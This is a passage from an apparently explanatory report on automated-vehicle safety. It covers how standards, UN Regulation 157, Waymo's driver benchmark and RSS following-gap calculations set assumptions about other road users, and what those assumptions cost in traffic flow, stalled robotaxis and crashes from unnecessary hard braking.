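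An amendment, IEEE 2846a-2025, adds more situations and kinds of road users. In its May 2026 status report, IEEE (2026) counted the amendment as published, but buyers could get only the approved draft. The formal version was due that summer.

The same report lists the working group's eight voting members, all of them companies: Aurora, Denso, Foretellix, Qualcomm, Nvidia, Uber, Waymo and Zoox. Regulators such as the US Department of Transportation occasionally attend as observers. The interim chair, Francesca Favaro, works for the robotaxi operator Waymo, and the secretary works for its competitor Zoox. Favaro's predecessor was moving to a new position at Intel, Mobileye's parent company, when IEEE (2022) announced that she was taking over.

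Company engineers know better than most people what a planner can handle, and competitors can to some extent check each other's claims. But all eight companies develop, supply or use automated driving technology, so they share an interest in limits that let the cars drive briskly. No organization representing pedestrians, cyclists or crash victims has a vote on what a car may assume about the people it represents.

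### Fixing the ego vehicle's response instead

A regulator can avoid the question of what others might do by specifying the crashes that the car must be able to prevent. The main example is *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane-keeping systems. These systems drive a car without the driver's input on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and the version that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h.

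The regulation's general rule is that the system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. For some situations it says exactly what counts as preventable. One is the cut-in, where a slower vehicle moves into the lane just ahead. The system must avoid a collision if

TTC > v_rel/(2 · 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v_rel is the difference in speed. TTC, the time to collision, is the gap divided by v_rel, measured when the intruding vehicle's front tire is 0.3 meters past the lane marking. Multiplying both sides by v_rel shows where the formula comes from:

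gap > v_rel²/12 + 0.35 · v_rel

The first term is the distance the car closes while braking at 6 m/s² down to the other vehicle's speed. The second is the distance it closes in the 0.35 seconds before its brakes take effect. The formula therefore describes a standard system with a fixed delay and a fixed braking rate, and the real system must do at least as well.

Suppose an automated car is traveling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) when a van moves into its lane at 20 m/s. The formula requires the system to avoid a collision only if the time to collision exceeds 0.83 + 0.35 = 1.18 seconds, which is a gap of 11.8 meters at their closing speed of 10 m/s. The system must therefore avoid the van if it comes in 15 meters ahead, but the formula doesn't require it to succeed if the gap is 10 meters.

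With the earlier parameters, RSS would require a gap of 90 meters between the same two vehicles, mainly because it allows for the possibility that the van may brake to a halt at 8 m/s² after moving in. The UN formula applies only if the van keeps its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, during which the gap shrinks by another 7.2 meters. So the regulation does have an adversary set, which consists of drivers who cut in closely, but visibly and without braking.

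Neither the cut-in formula nor the rule on braking by the car ahead covers a driver who cuts in and then brakes. The braking rule makes an exception when a cut-in has just shortened the gap. If the van braked at 8 m/s² as soon as it was in the lane, a car with the delay and braking assumed in the formula would need a gap of about 60 meters rather than 12. The regulation states that the system might not fully avoid a collision outside the specified conditions, but forbids it to switch itself off or change its strategy unreasonably.

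When no vehicle has cut in, the rule on braking is stricter than RSS because the system must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead that brakes as hard as it physically can. The regulators could require this because they also prescribed the gap, which is 26.7 meters at 60 km/h. At that speed and gap, if the vehicle ahead brakes to a stop at 10 m/s² and the automated car takes half a second to react, the automated car needs to brake at only about 4.3 m/s² to stop behind it.

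The regulation also directly sets a few limits on others' conduct. Before the system changes lanes, if it detects nobody approaching in the target lane, it must assume that a vehicle is just beyond the range of its rear sensors and exceeding the speed limit by 30 km/h, up to a maximum of 160 km/h. That driver must be able to stay at least as far back as the automated car travels in one second, by braking at no more than 3 m/s² starting 0.4 seconds after the lane change begins. If the automated car is traveling at 100 km/h and the hidden one at 160 km/h, the gap shrinks by 6.7 meters before the hidden car brakes and by 46.3 meters while it brakes. Another 27.8 meters must remain, so the rear sensors must reach about 81 meters.

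Parts of the German autobahn have no speed limit. A driver doing 200 km/h who was just out of range would have to brake at about 5.5 m/s² to avoid hitting the automated car, almost twice what the rule intends. On those roads, regulators chose to leave out behavior that is both common and legal. The limit for pedestrians is similarly mild. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the system must avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at no more than 5 km/h (1.4 m/s), which is slower than the average walking speed in some of the studies that IEEE reviewed. That matters less because pedestrians aren't supposed to be on these roads.

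For situations the formulas did not cover, the original 2021 text, reprinted by the legal database Lexploria, required the system to minimize risks at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" could. To make this measurable, the current version has an annex with two computer models of such a driver. If the model driver would have avoided a crash, the crash counts as preventable. One model reacts only once a danger is established, while the other, the fuzzy safety model, also slows down in anticipation. Researchers later applied both to 38 recorded near-crashes caused by cut-ins, and the models performed rather differently from the human drivers.

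### Waymo's model of an attentive driver

Waymo has built its own driver models for the same purpose. The earlier one, NIEON (non-impaired, eyes on conflict), represents a driver who is sober, rested and already looking toward the conflict. It estimates when such a driver would react, timed from the moment of surprise, when another road user stops doing what the driver expected.

In June 2026 Waymo (2026) introduced a successor called the Reference Driver, or ReD, developed with Delft University of Technology. ReD also models what the driver would do after reacting. Waymo uses it to assess how well its cars avoid crashes and calls it a benchmark for a careful and competent driver.

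Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, explain how the model works. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience according to which living things act so as to keep surprise low over time. For a driver, a collision would be a very large surprise, and an uneventful trip in the right lane is what she expects and prefers. The simulated driver repeats four steps:

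1. It perceives the other vehicle by how large it looks and how quickly that size changes. Below a certain rate it notices nothing, so it recognizes distant braking late.
2. It imagines many paths that the other vehicle could physically take, and favors those that comply with traffic norms, such as staying in lane or yielding.
3. It adds up surprise, measured by how bad its current plan has come to look. It makes a new plan only when the total passes a threshold.
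4. It samples a limited number of new plans and chooses the one with the lowest "expected free energy". This score counts against collisions, thin safety margins, lost speed, leaving the lane and harsh braking or steering, and in favor of gaining useful information.

In one simulation, two cars were driving at 15 m/s, 1.5 seconds apart, when the one in front braked hard. The simulated driver of the rear car took 0.6 seconds to notice, another 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise to form a new plan, and 0.2 seconds to move its foot to the brake. This total response time of 1.4 seconds depended on the situation and was not fixed in advance.

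The adversary set in the second step changes during the drive. If the other driver starts to break a norm, the model stops favoring lawful paths and includes anything that driver could physically do. This resembles the legal principle of trust, which lets a driver expect others to follow the rules until there are signs that they won't. When Schumann and colleagues removed the preference for lawful paths, the simulated driver became unrealistically cautious in ordinary traffic because it had to plan for every physically possible path.

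The same change made the simulated driver safer at an intersection. In that test, another car turned right on red into its lane without stopping or yielding. The complete model predicted that the other car would yield, so it reacted later and often crashed, as human participants in a driving simulator had. Without the preference for lawful paths, the model avoided nearly every collision.

The researchers wanted the model to fail in the same situations as people, and it mostly does. In a British simulator study, an oncoming car drifted into the participant's lane. Most participants avoided the car when it crossed at a steep angle or came only partway in. At an angle in between, most of them crashed, and the model crashed in 82.3% of its runs. When the model could compare ten times as many plans before choosing one, it crashed in 51.6%. In the intersection test, which the researchers had not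 used to adjust the model, its typical reaction times were generally within about 0.2 seconds of the participants'.

Such a match makes the model useful for explaining human crashes, but it creates a problem for a benchmark. The experiments show that the model resembles the people who took part, who were not selected for being careful or competent. Distraction may explain why about 10% of participants in the harder intersection test crashed without any visible reaction, and the model leaves it out, so the model is closer to an ordinary driver who is paying attention. An automated car could crash in most of the in-between drifts and still match that driver, even though a computer can compare far more plans in the same time.

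Part of the human delay is a sensible wait for more information, so the delay alone doesn't justify using a faster planner as the benchmark. One version tested had no uncertainty about where the other car would go. It swerved early and never collided with the drifting car. But if the oncoming driver had returned to his own lane, the early swerve could have caused a collision.

The model has other limits that matter for a regulator. Schumann and colleagues tuned its parameters by hand and programmed only the norms that each test required. Other road users in the simulation do not react to the simulated driver. The model's visual component is designed for vehicles straight ahead and would need more work to represent how a driver sees a pedestrian stepping in from the side. The tests took place in English-speaking countries, and the norms may not apply elsewhere.

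Four of the paper's seven authors work for Waymo, the company whose cars are measured against the benchmark. The paper discloses its assumptions and the model's failures, and the data come from other laboratories. Outsiders can examine the code, which Waymo has released for research, teaching and other non-commercial use, but a competitor would probably need Waymo's permission to base a commercial safety case on it. Waymo says it is working with regulators and the engineering association SAE toward agreement on how to use such models. If they adopted this one unchanged, they would also adopt many choices that Waymo employees helped to make, such as how much surprise the modeled driver tolerates before acting.

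### Where regulation stands

On June 24, 2026, the UN forum that harmonizes vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. The rules cover systems that do all of the driving, on any kind of road where the manufacturer can show they are safe. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that there were two votes on identical rules because countries belong to two treaties. Parties to the 1958 agreement, including European countries and Japan, accept each other's vehicle approvals. The United States, Canada and China voted under a 1998 agreement, which doesn't provide for mutual recognition.

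Manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk, run an audited safety management system, record safety data and keep monitoring the cars after they are on sale. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the UN's economic commission for Europe says that automated driving must match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver. WAM expected the rules to take effect in about a month, whereas an official quoted by The Korea Herald expected January 2027. (The two treaties have different procedures, which may explain the difference.)

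A general standard like this needs specific rules, and China has started writing them into national law. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the industry ministry is preparing mandatory standards that build on the UN rules and add more detailed technical requirements. They will apply to cars that may ask a person to take over (Level 3) and cars that don't need a person to take over within their operating area (Level 4).

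Britain uses almost the same human standard. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles, aimed at making authorized vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The phrase comes from criminal law, which defines careless driving as driving below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver. British courts have long applied this standard to individual people after the fact, but they have never had to turn it into a maximum walking speed or a braking limit.

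In July 2026, Stillman reported in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) wants to define "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles and ways to measure them. The agency will first ask the public and the industry for comments, and aims to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, wants manufacturers to be able to know "with certainty" whether a vehicle complies. The plan followed several incidents in which automated cars drove through construction zones at speed, failed to stop for school buses, or got in the way of emergency crews.

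In those incidents, the cars did not handle common driving situations as a person would. The failures had little to do with how hard another driver might brake. A list of competencies can address such failures one by one, but a manufacturer who knows the exact test can tune the car to it. A car that passes the UN cut-in formula when the van holds a constant speed may still do badly when the van brakes.

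### Who should choose?

Setting a limit on assumed pedestrian speed depends partly on the factual question of how often pedestrians run into the road and how fast. It also requires a value judgment about how rare that behavior must be before a car may ignore it, which depends on how much weight each person's risk is given. A lower limit saves passengers time and keeps traffic moving but gives less protection to the few people who run. IEEE's phrase "credible or measurable" doesn't separate the factual question from the value judgment, and it leaves both to the developer.

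Developers are well placed to judge how people behave on the road, because their cars record more encounters than anyone else's. They also know best which numerical limits their software can use. But they have a conflict of interest in deciding which behavior a car should allow for, since they profit from faster trips while people outside the car bear much of the risk. Liability for crashes only partly corrects this. A developer may owe less or nothing when its car injures someone who acted outside the assumed limits, so a developer that chooses those limits can also influence when it has to pay.

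A standards body like IEEE's working group can agree on situations, definitions and methods, so that one company's braking limit means the same as another's. But as long as only companies vote, it shouldn't decide how much risk pedestrians have to accept. Its members seem to have partly recognized this, since they left the values open, but each company then decides for itself.

Regulators have the best claim to decide how rare a behavior must be before it no longer counts as reasonably foreseeable, because they answer to people both inside and outside the car. They have already put such numbers in the lane-keeping rules, including one for speeding drivers whom the car cannot see. But these numbers fit only one narrow kind of driving, omit cases such as a driver who cuts in and then brakes, and depend on data that regulators get mostly from the industry. One set of values would also not suit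 every country, and it would become outdated as people change how they behave around automated cars.

The human benchmark tests whether a good driver would have coped with the same situation, so nobody has to list every kind of behavior in advance. This makes it well suited to unforeseen cases. It cannot completely replace limits on what other road users are assumed to do, because a planner has to choose a speed before a conflict begins, and a model of the good driver also depends on assumptions about how others will behave.

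The most defensible approach would have regulators set numerical limits for the minimum range of behavior by other road users that a vehicle must account for in common situations, and use a human benchmark for the rest. Developers could be more cautious than the minimum. Where regulators set no values, developers could choose their own, but they should have to disclose them and how often people exceed them on the road. An independent body, rather than the company under test, should maintain the benchmark driver and decide how careful that driver is.

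The courts' task would then be narrower than it is with human drivers, but still important. Courts see the cases in which someone acted outside the assumed limits, along with evidence about the place and the people involved. A regulator could turn a ruling like the BGH's on refuse trucks into a numerical limit, and every car could receive it in the next software update.

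## How much traffic flow does caution cost, and when does the car get stuck?

The limits on what a car must expect from others also determine how close it may drive to them, and so how many cars fit on a road. In the RSS example with both cars at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the ego vehicle had to stay 58 meters back. The table below changes one bound at a time. Its last column gives the most traffic one lane could carry if every car were 5 meters long and kept exactly the required gap.

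| Change to the example | Gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58 m | 1,700 |
| Car in front brakes at up to 6 m/s², not 8 | 40 m | 2,420 |
| Car in front brakes at up to 10 m/s², not 8 | 70 m | 1,450 |
| Ego vehicle brakes at no less than 6 m/s², not 5 | 42 m | 2,310 |
| Ego vehicle brakes at no less than 4 m/s², not 5 | 83 m | 1,230 |
| Ego vehicle responds in 1 second, not 0.5 | 84 m | 1,210 |
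| Ego vehicle never accelerates while responding | 49 m | 2,010 |

A crowded American freeway lane can carry a little over 2,000 cars an hour, and the choice of bounds decides whether RSS cars would match today's traffic flow. Two of the changes concern another driver's behavior, and the others, which matter just as much, describe the ego vehicle. A company can therefore shorten its cars' following gaps a good deal with better brakes and faster software, without making more favorable assumptions about other drivers.

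Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, which accompanies its open-source RSS software, shows how cautious assumptions increase the required following distance at city speeds. At 50 km/h, with a two-second response time, the required gap is 40 meters if the following car holds its speed while responding. If it might accelerate at 4 m/s² during those two seconds, the gap doubles to about 80 meters. German drivers learn to keep a gap in meters equal to half their speed in km/h, which is 25 meters at this speed. Intel warns that a wide spread between the assumed minimum and maximum values makes it impossible to drive in dense traffic.

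Intel's suggested starting values, which include a response time of one second and an acceleration of 3.5 m/s², give a gap of 41 meters. Intel also suggests assuming that the ego vehicle won't accelerate past the speed limit. If the car is already driving at the limit, this alone cuts the gap to 26 meters, almost exactly the gap under the German rule.

The sideways limits are harder to justify. A car 2 meters wide in the middle of a 3-meter lane has half a meter on each side, so two cars can pass each other only if neither is assumed to drift more than that. Intel therefore suggests a maximum sideways acceleration of 0.2 m/s² during a two-second response time, followed by sideways braking of at least 0.8 m/s², which adds up to exactly half a meter of drift. The acceleration limit comes from the width of the lane, not from measurements of how people steer. A neighboring driver who accelerates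 sideways faster than that is outside the adversary set.

### How closely people follow each other

*Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) applies RSS to drone recordings of German highways and sets the ego vehicle's minimum braking at 6 m/s² so that the RSS gap roughly matches the half-speedometer rule. With the paper's other values (a response time of 0.6 seconds, acceleration of 5 m/s² and braking by the car in front of up to 8 m/s²), the formula gives a gap of 48 meters at 100 km/h.

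The rule amounts to a gap of 1.8 seconds at any speed, but many drivers keep less. In *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior* (2018), the average time gap on highways was 1.42 seconds and the extreme value was 0.44 seconds, or 39 and 12 meters at 100 km/h. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) compares 14 million data points from Waymo's public recordings with a safety-distance rule taken from traffic law. Just over half of the drivers kept strictly to this legal rule, and most of the rest deviated from it only moderately.

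In *Can Automated Road Vehicles Harmonize with Traffic Flow*, Althoff and Lösch asked whether a car that always keeps a safe distance would fit in among human drivers. Using recordings of about 8,500 vehicles on US 101 and a boulevard in Los Angeles, they judged whether each gap was safe for a human who needs two seconds to react and for a computer that needs 0.3 seconds. On the highway, 61% of the gaps were too short for a human and 1% were too short for the computer; on the boulevard, the figures were 52% and 3%. An automated car could apparently follow as closely as people do and almost always be safe.

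They also examined the common objection that keeping a safe gap makes a car less safe because it invites others to cut in. Immediately after a cut-in on the highway, the gap behind the merging car was too short for a human driver in 79% of cases and for the computer in 14%. A fair number of drivers had moved into gaps that were already unsafe before they cut in, so driving closer to the car ahead wouldn't reliably keep them out.

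These results depend heavily on the assumption that both cars brake equally hard, at 8 m/s². The safe gap between two cars at the same speed is then the distance the rear car covers during its reaction time. At 40 km/h, this gap is 3.3 meters for the computer. The RSS formula, with the same reaction time but the braking limits of the earlier example, requires 10 meters. At 108 km/h, the two gaps are 9 and 48 meters. So automated cars would fit into traffic easily if they could count on braking as hard as the car in front.

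### Slopes, curves and ice

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) explains why an ego vehicle usually can't count on braking as hard as the car ahead. The driver ahead may have fitted better brakes or tires, while the ego vehicle's own brakes may be hot, wet or worn. On a snowy road, the car ahead may brake on a cleared track while the ego vehicle, slightly to one side, has its wheels on ice. Intel funded the work and employed Weast.

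Slopes and curves also affect how hard a car can brake. On a downhill slope, gravity works against the brakes, and the greatest possible deceleration is g(μ cos θ − sin θ), where g is 9.8 m/s², θ is the angle of the slope and μ is the coefficient of friction between the tires and the road. In a curve, the tires use part of their grip to turn the car, which leaves less for braking.

Suppose the ego vehicle is traveling at 90 km/h on a road where μ is 0.6, which allows it to brake at 5.9 m/s² on the flat. If it may accelerate at 3 m/s² during a response time of half a second, and the car in front may brake at 1 g, it needs a gap of about 40 meters. On a 10% downhill slope, with the car in front already on the flat, its braking falls to 4.9 m/s² and the gap grows to 53 meters. In a level curve with a radius of 200 meters, the gap is 51 meters. On packed snow with μ at 0.2, the 10% slope halves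 the car's deceleration and doubles its braking distance. On ice with μ at 0.1, the same slope cancels the braking completely, so the car can't stop.

Koopman and his co-authors calculated the required following distance at 90 km/h for many combinations of braking limits. If the ego vehicle can count on braking at 0.6 g or more and the car in front brakes at no more than 1 g, the distance is 40.5 meters. If the ego vehicle might be on ice and can count on only 0.05 g, it needs 695 meters. A single set of worst-case values for all roads and weather would require 695 meters even on a dry summer day, which other drivers wouldn't tolerate.

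Their remedy is to divide driving conditions into many narrow categories, which they call micro operational design domains. One might be a flat, dry, divided highway at 54 to 56 mph, and another a steep road with patches of ice. Engineers work out the worst case for each category, and the car switches between categories as conditions change. For example, it might slow down before a bridge in near-freezing weather because bridges freeze first.

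The same method works for hidden people. The car normally assumes a low risk that a child will run out from behind a parked vehicle, because assuming that a child is about to run out from behind every one would cause permanent gridlock. When a ball rolls into the street, the car switches to a category in which a child is likely to follow, and slows to a crawl. German courts treat warning signs in much the same way.

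The proof now holds only while the car is in the right category. Koopman and colleagues acknowledge this, but see an advantage in having all the uncertainty in one place. They leave the mathematics of switching between categories to later work. The method also has trouble when conditions change mid-maneuver, such as when a car starts braking on dry asphalt and slides onto ice halfway down a hill.

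### Braking earlier and more gently

In *Vision Zero*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018) of Mobileye argue that caution need not slow traffic. They note that lowering a speed limit from 50 to 30 km/h increases travel time by 66%, and instead propose an RSS system for human-driven cars that intervenes only when someone gets too close.

Existing emergency brakes activate when the time to collision falls to one or two seconds. If a car doing 10 m/s is 3 centimeters behind one doing 9.99 m/s, the time to collision is three seconds, so the emergency brake does nothing. The proposed system would act as soon as the RSS distance is too short. It would build up its braking gradually, so that a false alarm wouldn't jolt the driver or surprise the car behind. (Hard braking can injure people, which is a separate cost.)

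But gentle braking needs more room. Take two cars at 30 m/s again, with up to 8 m/s² of braking by the car in front and no response time. If the rear car brakes at 5 m/s² immediately, it needs a gap of 34 meters. If its braking increases by 3 m/s² each second, up to 5 m/s², it needs 58 meters. An average driver with a time gap of 1.42 seconds is only 43 meters behind at that speed, so with these values the system would keep slowing down average drivers.

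Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect that most drivers won't mind such interventions, but they didn't measure the effect on traffic. They also estimate that the system could prevent about 99% of front-to-rear crashes, assuming it fails in at most one dangerous situation in a hundred.

### The freezing robot problem

Longer gaps reduce the number of cars a road can carry, but each car can still drive. A car gets stuck when it has no path left that it considers safe. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem, a term from *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010). A robot in a crowd stops or makes pointless detours because the area where it predicts people may walk soon grows to cover the whole room.

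Trautman and Krause argued that better prediction alone isn't enough to keep a robot from getting stuck in a dense crowd. Even if the robot knew exactly where each person would walk without the robot there, it would find every route blocked, because those paths leave no opening wide enough for it. People get through crowds because others lean or step aside for them. The robot therefore has to predict its own movements and other people's together, including the room they will make for it.

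Trautman, Ma and colleagues later tested this in a busy university cafeteria (*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, 2013). Over 488 runs, a planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as one that modeled it. Modeling cooperation also made the robot less hesitant.

### Merging into a gap that is too short

Merging poses the same problem on the road. *Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity* (Shetty, Yu and colleagues, 2020) calculates the gap an automated car needs to join a freeway lane safely whatever the drivers ahead and behind do. In the worst case, the driver ahead brakes to a stop while the driver behind accelerates until he notices the merging car and reacts.

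If all three vehicles have the same speed v, the required gap is

vρ₁ + vρ₂ + ½aρ₂² + [(v + aρ₂)² − v²]/(2b) + L

The first term is the distance the automated car covers in its reaction time ρ₁ of 0.83 seconds. The next three terms are distances for the driver behind. He travels vρ₂ in his reaction time ρ₂ of 2.5 seconds, travels another ½aρ₂² because he accelerates at a = 3 m/s² during that time, and needs extra distance to brake from his higher speed at b = 4 m/s². The last term, L, is the automated car's length of 4 meters. At 11.4 m/s (41 km/h), the terms are 9.5, 28.5, 9.4, 28.4 and 4 meters, which total about 80 meters.

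In what the team calls the single-event case, the driver ahead still brakes to a stop but the driver behind doesn't accelerate. The third and fourth terms disappear, leaving 42 meters. The team's own results, which use speeds from the US 101 recordings, are slightly higher:

| Time of day | Speed in the lane | Observed gap | Needed, single event | Needed, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7:50–8:05 | 48 km/h | 43 m | 52 m | 94 m |
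| 8:05–8:20 | 41 km/h | 36 m | 46 m | 84 m |
| 8:20–8:35 | 35 km/h | 27 m | 41 m | 76 m |

The gaps people used were less than half as long as the worst case requires, and too short even for the single event. A car that waited for either guarantee would sit at the end of the ramp for most of the rush hour.

Much of this depends on how quickly the driver behind reacts. With a reaction time of one second, the worst case at 41 km/h requires a gap of only 36 meters, the same as the observed gap. But one second would be optimistic, since according to studies that Althoff and Lösch cite, most people start to react in about a second but take more than two to brake fully. Shetty's team chose 2.5 seconds from road design guidelines that cover about 95% of drivers.

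Accepting a small risk doesn't always help either. Shetty and colleagues also consider a car waiting to turn left while other vehicles block its view of oncoming traffic. The car can guarantee a safe turn only if oncoming drivers go no faster than 17 mph. So the researchers let it accept the same crash risk as drivers at the San Francisco intersection with the most left-turn crashes. With oncoming traffic at 25 mph, the car may then turn if oncoming cars pass less often than about once every 48 seconds. To be 99.99% sure that traffic is that light, it would have to watch an empty lane for 443 seconds.

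That figure exaggerates the difficulty because it assumes the car arrives knowing nothing about the intersection. A fleet that had recorded traffic there on earlier days could start with a good estimate. Settling for 95% certainty would also reduce the wait to about 145 seconds, still longer than most drivers would tolerate.

### Asking others to make room

People merge into short gaps because the gaps widen. In the middle row of the table, the observed gap is 10 meters too small for the single event, but it grows by 10 meters if the driver behind goes 1 m/s slower for ten seconds. A planner that models this response can signal, edge toward the lane, and complete the merge once the gap opens, while one that treats the other driver's speed as independent of its own actions has no basis for starting.

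The new assumption is that the driver behind has noticed the car and is willing to cooperate. If the planner uses this assumption only to begin the maneuver, and still checks the actual gap before moving over, an uncooperative driver only delays the car. If the car moves over based on a prediction that there will be room, it may end up much too close to the other vehicle, as happened in Zhou and colleagues' simulations when the other driver slowed down less than predicted.

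Shetty's team would rather have the vehicles agree by radio. Communication can also shorten following distances. *An Efficient Safety-oriented Car-following Model for Connected Automated Vehicles Considering Discrete Signals* (2023) reports that its model for connected cars is more efficient than RSS, with average gains of 17% at 40 km/h, 29% at 80 km/h and 38% at 120 km/h. With a communication delay of 0.1 seconds, the time gap can be as short as 0.45 seconds, about a third of the human highway average mentioned above. This only works if the car ahead has a working transmitter and sends true information. Shetty's team acknowledges that malicious messages could endanger the car, and that equipping enough vehicles and roads would take a long time.

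### Planning for what the car will see later

Another remedy relies only on the car's ability to respond to what it sees later, and needs no cooperation. Backward reachable tubes already account for this ability for pairs of vehicles. *Comprehensive Reactive Safety* (Da, 2022) builds it into the planner, which produces a strategy instead of a single path.

Imagine a car overtaking a much slower one in the next lane. The slow driver may stay there or change lanes, so the reachable set soon covers both lanes and a conventional planner has to brake. But he can't block both at once. The strategy therefore contains two paths, one for each choice, and it must satisfy two conditions:

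- Each path must avoid a collision in the future for which the planner made it. It doesn't have to be safe in the others.
- Two paths must stay identical until the car has had time to tell the corresponding futures apart.

The second condition keeps the planner from relying on knowledge it doesn't have yet. At any moment, the car follows a path that fits everything it has seen so far. If one of the predicted futures occurs, the car will have been on the safe path for that future the whole time, so it avoids a collision.

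Da works for the self-driving company QCraft and used its own simulator to compare the method with a planner that computes one path around all reachable sets.

| Simulated situation | Single path | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Goes first at an uncontrolled intersection | 12% | 36% |
| Goes first when an oncoming car may turn left across its path | 34% | 57% |
| Completes an overtaking maneuver | 0% | 100% |
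| Merges before the fourth car passes | 30% | 88% |
| Collides while merging | 16% | 5% |

The merging test was deliberately difficult, with closely spaced cars that might brake or hold their speed. Some squeezed the automated car between them in ways Da calls unrealistic or malicious. The strategy planner still collided less often and merged sooner than the other planner, so at least part of the other planner's caution did not make it safer.

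The comparison probably overstates the method's advantage, because the other planner was unusually rigid. The Munich researchers' cars, which need only a checked fallback maneuver for a short stretch of the planned path, would likely have done better. The simulated drivers also followed simple scripts.

The strategy replaces assumptions about other people with assumptions about the car's own perception. Da's planner takes 0.1 seconds to recognize a change. If it needed half a second to tell a lane change from a slight drift, then at a closing speed of 10 m/s the gap would shrink by another 4 meters before the car could react. The planner's list of possible futures must also include what actually happens. If the sensors fail after the car has committed itself, the strategy is useless because the car can't tell which path to follow. Da accepts that the car would need a separate emergency plan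 for this, which might not exist in dense traffic.

### When others learn that the car always yields

Other road users have not yet changed their behavior in response to the car's caution, but over time they might. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) describes crossing the street as a game of chicken. The pedestrian wants to cross without waiting and the driver wants to continue without slowing, but both want to avoid a collision. Outside crosswalks, pedestrians usually yield because a driver might be distracted, drunk or unwilling to stop.

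In a simple version of the game, a pedestrian steps out if w > pc, where w is the value to her of not waiting, p is the probability that the driver doesn't yield, and c is the cost of being hit. If saving ten seconds is worth 5 cents to her and being hit would cost the equivalent of a million dollars, she steps out only if p is below one in 20 million. A sensible person wouldn't trust an unknown driver that much, so she waits. If she believes that an automated car always stops, p is practically zero and she has no reason to wait.

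If someone steps out every ten seconds on a busy street and takes six seconds to clear the lane, cars can move for only four seconds in every ten. Millard-Ball concluded that automated cars could be at a disadvantage in city traffic, but he also expected a shift toward neighborhoods that suit pedestrians better.

A narrower adversary set wouldn't stop pedestrians from exploiting the car's duty to brake. Under RSS, the car must still brake if a pedestrian steps out while it can stop, whatever it assumed beforehand. Removing that duty would mean threatening to hit people, so the practical solutions are outside the planner, such as well-placed crossings and traffic rules that cities enforce. Human drivers can exploit cautious cars in the same way by cutting in front of them.

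A planner can give way unnecessarily even when no people are present. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) reported that harmless objects at the side of the road could make open-source driving systems stop or give up a maneuver although the lane was clear. The planners had treated the objects as if they might enter the car's path. Somebody could exploit this deliberately, but ordinary roadside clutter could presumably have the same effect. Here the car can be less cautious without being less safe if it recognizes that an object such as a cardboard box won't move into the road on its own.

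### Stalled and assertive robotaxis

Robotaxis have blocked streets in several cities. A car may have stopped because its planner found no safe action, because its software failed, or because it was waiting for help from a remote operator. These cases look the same to bystanders, but the car isn't necessarily overcautious in all of them.

Two of these causes combined during a power outage in San Francisco on December 20, 2025. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city, and many Waymo cars stopped in the street. According to Waymo, its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and handled more than 7,000 of them that day, but they sometimes asked a remote employee to confirm that it was safe to go. The outage caused so many requests at once that some cars waited a long time for an answer.

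Waymo had introduced the confirmation step as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. The step delays a single car at a single broken light by a few seconds, but it became a problem because hundreds of cars depended on the same employees at once. Giving the cars more information about the outage would have shortened the queue, because they would have needed to ask less often. Changing the assumed limits on other drivers' behavior would have made little difference.

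Waymo has also changed how its cars drive in normal conditions. In late 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that they had become noticeably more assertive in San Francisco, for example when changing lanes, and Waymo confirmed that this was intentional. The company reasoned that very passive cars can disrupt traffic. That fits the merging results, in which a planner that waited for a guaranteed gap would hardly ever move. But we can't tell from observers' impressions whether traffic flowed better, or whether other drivers had to brake to make room.

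## When does defensive driving itself cause crashes?

An automated car that brakes hard for a danger that isn't there can cause a crash. This happens when the planner's adversary set, or its prediction of what others will do, includes a harmful action that nobody is about to take. A harmless movement, such as a cyclist rolling up to a crosswalk, then looks like the start of that action. The safety layer, which overrides the planned path when a collision seems possible, has little time left and brakes as hard as it can. The driver behind sees an open road ahead of the automated car, expects the car to keep going, and can't stop in time. A sudden swerve can likewise leave a driver in the next lane too little time to react.

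Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, described such a crash in a chronology it filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. On April 24, 2024, one of its test cars in Las Vegas braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it. A motorcyclist behind the car had just accelerated, apparently to overtake, and hit it from behind.

### How a hard stop uses up the gap

Suppose the automated car is doing 50 km/h and the driver behind keeps the highway average of 1.42 seconds mentioned earlier, which is 20 meters at this speed. He takes two seconds to get his brakes fully on and then slows at 8 m/s². He needs 28 meters for the reaction and 12 for the braking, or 40 in all. Besides his 20-meter gap, he can use whatever distance the automated car covers before it stops, and that depends on how hard it brakes:

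| Automated car brakes to a stop at | Driver behind |
|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | Gets no closer than 10 m |
| 4 m/s² | Stops 4 m short |
| 5 m/s² | Hits it at 13 km/h |
| 6 m/s² | Hits it at 29 km/h |
| 8 m/s² | Hits it at 41 km/h |

The limit is about 4.8 m/s², which happens to be just below the UN lane-keeping regulation's 5 m/s² threshold for emergency braking. A driver who reacts faster or keeps a longer gap can cope with harder braking, while one who is looking at a phone can cope with less.

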